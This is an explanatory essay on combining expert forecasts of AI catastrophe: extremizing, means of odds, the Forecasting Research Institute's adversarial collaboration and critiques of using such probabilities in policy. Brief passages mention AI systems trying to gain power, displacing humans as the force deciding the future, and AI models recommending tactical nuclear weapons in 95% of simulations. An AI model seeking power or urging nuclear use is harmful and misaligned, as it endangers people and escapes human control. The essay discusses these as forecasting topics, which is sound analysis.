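Moving a forecast away from 50% can be a mistake when the event is rare. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent and both started from 50%, each found reasons to think a catastrophe less likely, and their combined forecast should be about 4%. But if both started from a base rate of 10%, each found reasons to think one more likely than that, and the same calculation gives 28%.

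How to adjust an average forecast depends on where the forecasters started. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving the average away from the base rate, not away from 50%. Its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set, and more often when forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, worked out how much accuracy this kind of adjustment can guarantee. They use forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth. Suppose growth has averaged 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. Their average is 1.3%. An analyst who moves it 1.5 times as far from 3% gets

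3% + 1.5 × (1.33% − 3%) ≈ 0.5%

The factor they recommend approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. They compare each method with an ideal forecaster who has all the experts' information. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% of the ideal forecaster's improvement over the starting estimate. Averaging guarantees about 34%, and averaging followed by their adjustment guarantees 41%.

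These guarantees hold only if each extra expert's information tends to add less than the last. Suppose two people each see a different one of two flipped coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Both will say 50%, although together they know the answer, and no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that no single extremizing factor is best for every group. For example, if the experts all know the same things, it is best not to extremize.

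Someone has to choose the extremizing factor, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that this adds a free parameter. An analyst can estimate the factor for election forecasts from hundreds of past questions. There are no such questions for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the analyst's choice of factor may determine the answer.

### One person's 97% and a crowd's 70%

Moving one person's extreme forecast towards the middle and moving a crowd's average away from it correct different errors. Suppose a forecaster, Lena, gives an event 97%, the highest figure in a crowd whose average is 70%. Her figure is probably the highest partly because she overestimated the evidence for the event, so a reader who has only her forecast should lower it.

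Averaging mostly cancels other people's misreadings, which go both ways, but not their caution about missing information, which moves all their forecasts towards the same starting point. If that point was 50%, extremizing with a = 1.5 raises the crowd's 70% to 78%. A reader who has the whole crowd's forecasts can use that figure without correcting Lena's forecast separately, because her error is already averaged with everyone else's.

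This works only if the crowd's errors are at least partly independent. Baron and colleagues note that overconfidence can reduce or reverse the need for extremizing, and they later found groups for which the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the members' forecasts were much too extreme. Fifty employees of one AI company who all expect current methods to keep improving are more like one forecaster than 50 independent ones, so their average may need moderating just as Lena's forecast does.

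### An attempt to make the two sides agree

Pooling would matter less if specialists and generalists could talk until they agreed. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they could, with 11 participants who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the project an "adversarial collaboration" because people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

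The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

Their main task was to find "cruxes", the short-run questions that would do most to change their minds about 2100. A crux has to be consistent with what a person believes now:

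Current probability = P(yes) × probability after a yes + P(no) × probability after a no

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%, which average 25% when weighted by the chance of each answer. For at least half of the people in each group, the best question was at least about as useful as this one. But a question that would change one group's estimates often wouldn't change the other's. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go. The sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help develop lethal technologies or try to gain power in practice, because they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

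By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes overstate how far the groups persuaded each other, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. Karger and colleagues report a similar result from the earlier, longer XPT, in which four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, moved neither specialists nor superforecasters much.

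The two groups seem to have started from different assumptions about history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and expected humans to fare badly once AI was much more capable than they are. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

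The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show how far apart specialists and generalists usually are. The 11 opinions in each group also weren't independent. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but it means people in each group were partly relying on one another.

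### Is the pooled risk 10% or 1.7%?

A reader who wants one number from the two final medians gets very different answers from the two averages:

Arithmetic mean = (20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Geometric mean of odds = √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%

The choice between 1.7% and 10% depends on why the groups disagree. If both misjudged the same evidence, one too high and the other too low, 1.7% is a reasonable compromise. If one group's picture of history is roughly right and the other's is wrong, the answer should be near 20% or near 0.12%, and giving each an even chance produces 10%. The collaboration fits the second explanation better, because the groups understood each other's arguments and still disagreed about where to start. But the even chance is an assumption, and a reader who thinks the sceptics are four times as likely to be right would get about 4%.

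Extremizing would be a mistake here. The groups had spent eight weeks sharing their evidence, so they had little unshared evidence left to combine. Moving the 10% away from 50% with a = 1.5 would cut it to under 4%, which amounts to siding with the sceptics without giving a reason. Moving it away from a base rate instead isn't an option, because nobody knows the base rate for AI catastrophes.

### A procedure

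Because one pooled number can hide so much, it is better to combine forecasts in stages:

1. Split the question into parts that different people know about, using scenarios that cover every possibility.
2. Weight each group on each part. Start with equal weights, and change them only for a reason such as a scored record or direct knowledge of the subject.
3. Check whether the groups used the same sources or would gain from the same answer. If they did, their agreement counts for less, and the result shouldn't be extremized.
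4. Allow for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.
5. Report a range that shows how much the answer depends on the weights.

Suppose Marco, an AI researcher, gives a 90% chance that a clash between American and Chinese forces will kill at least 100 people by 2040. He argues that AI will soon be able to find hidden missiles and submarines, and that whichever country fears losing its weapons will strike first. Whether AI can find them is mainly a technical question, but how governments would respond is a political one.

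All the forecasts below are invented, and so are the weights in brackets:

| | AI researchers | Conflict specialists | Superforecasters | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI can reliably find hidden weapons by 2035 | 50% (0.5) | 30% (0.2) | 30% (0.3) | 40% |
| Chance of a clash if it can | 60% (0.1) | 15% (0.5) | 10% (0.4) | 17.5% |
| Chance of a clash if it can't | 10% (0.1) | 4% (0.5) | 5% (0.4) | 5% |

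Putting the parts together gives

0.40 × 17.5% + 0.60 × 5% = 10%

The AI researchers get half the weight on the technical part but a tenth on the political parts. Research on AI can still inform the political parts. For example, Lohn cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations, but he adds that experts don't know how much people would defer to such advice in a real crisis.

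Suppose the superforecasters took their political figures largely from the conflict specialists' articles. The two groups together then provide little more evidence than one, so the reader shouldn't make the 10% more extreme. If the AI researchers work for companies that sell to the military, the reader has a reason to keep giving them little weight on the political parts, because fear of war may bring those companies contracts.

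The argument could also be wrong as a whole, for instance if missile detection has little to do with why such countries fight. Suppose the reader thinks the argument is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise forecast 5%, based on how often rival powers have clashed. The combined forecast is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%.

With the same allowance for error, the forecast falls to about 7% if the AI researchers get no weight on the political parts, and rises to about 13% if all three groups get equal weight throughout. A fair report would therefore be "about 9%, or 7–13% with other reasonable weights". It should add that the AI researchers' own answers imply 35%, while those of the other two groups imply about 7%, because that disagreement is much wider than the range. The choice of average matters little here, since using weighted geometric means of odds for each part would change the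 10% to 9%.

Marco's 90% is far above all of these figures. Even someone certain that AI will find the missiles, who accepted the other AI researchers' view of what would follow, would say only 60%. To defend the remaining 30 percentage points, Marco would have to explain what he knows about governments that the other researchers don't.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a procedure like this for some questions, such as when AI will pass a benchmark or how it will affect the labour market. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that it can't make estimates of existential catastrophe reliable. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and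 understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor see neither for AI catastrophe, so forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

They don't think a good track record can show whether that judgement is sound. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. On a mix of ordinary questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the log score to show reliably that the first is better, and about a trillion for the Brier score. Someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent record.

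This is a strong argument against relying on overall scores, but the error is easier to find than it looks from those numbers. If someone gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in a million, a scorer can check those forecasts separately. If none of 299 such events happened, the scorer would have good reason to doubt the 1%. The harder problem is that 299 forecasts about ordinary rare events may be weak evidence of how well the same person judges AI catastrophe.

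Pooling forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. If a hundred people all overestimate a risk tenfold, their average is also ten times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers and forecasters may both overestimate the risk from AI, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to join these communities. They would still trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, because they believe domain experts forecast worse. But the two groups were about equally accurate on the XPT questions resolved by 2025.

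They also object on grounds of legitimacy. They think a government that burdens particular companies and researchers by restricting the release of AI models owes them reasons they could accept, and that a number nobody can explain isn't such a reason.

The usual reply, like Katja Grace's defence of her surveys, is that governments can't avoid probabilities. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, even if they never state them. If a government weighs costs against benefits, a safety rule is worth adopting when

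Probability of catastrophe > cost of the rule / (share of the risk it removes × loss from the catastrophe)

Suppose a rule costs $50 billion, removes a tenth of the risk, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $20 trillion. The rule is then worth its cost if the risk is above 2.5%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if nobody has written down a number. The choice of pooling method would decide whether to adopt the rule, because a pooled estimate of 10% is above the threshold and one of 1.7% is below it.

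But $20 trillion is a very low value for avoiding human extinction. At $200 trillion the threshold falls to 0.25%, below both pooled figures. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability would justify almost any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of this, and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe. So the reply shows that governments act on implied probabilities, but not that multiplying an unreliable probability by an enormous loss is a good way to choose a policy.

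Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader, Aryeh Englander, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. He also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

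Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities but would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He compares the problem to a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Judging from the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but a minister given only that figure would not know that three sides are hidden. Depending on those sides, the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six.

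The extra answers could show what a disagreement is about. Lohn shows that the starting estimates of 25% and 0.1% could come from two groups who see equally strong evidence for catastrophe, if the sceptics also see much more evidence against it. He doubts that this is true of the actual participants, and he admits that his measures are as hard to get right as probabilities. But asking takes little effort, and a minister could use the answers to decide whether to pay for research into the unknowns or to act on what experts already know.

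Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought the exact number mattered less than the public argument suggests. One called a 1% risk high. Another wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. On that view, a government could start on precautions before deciding between 1.7% and 10%, but it would still have to explain to the companies it regulates why it takes either figure seriously.
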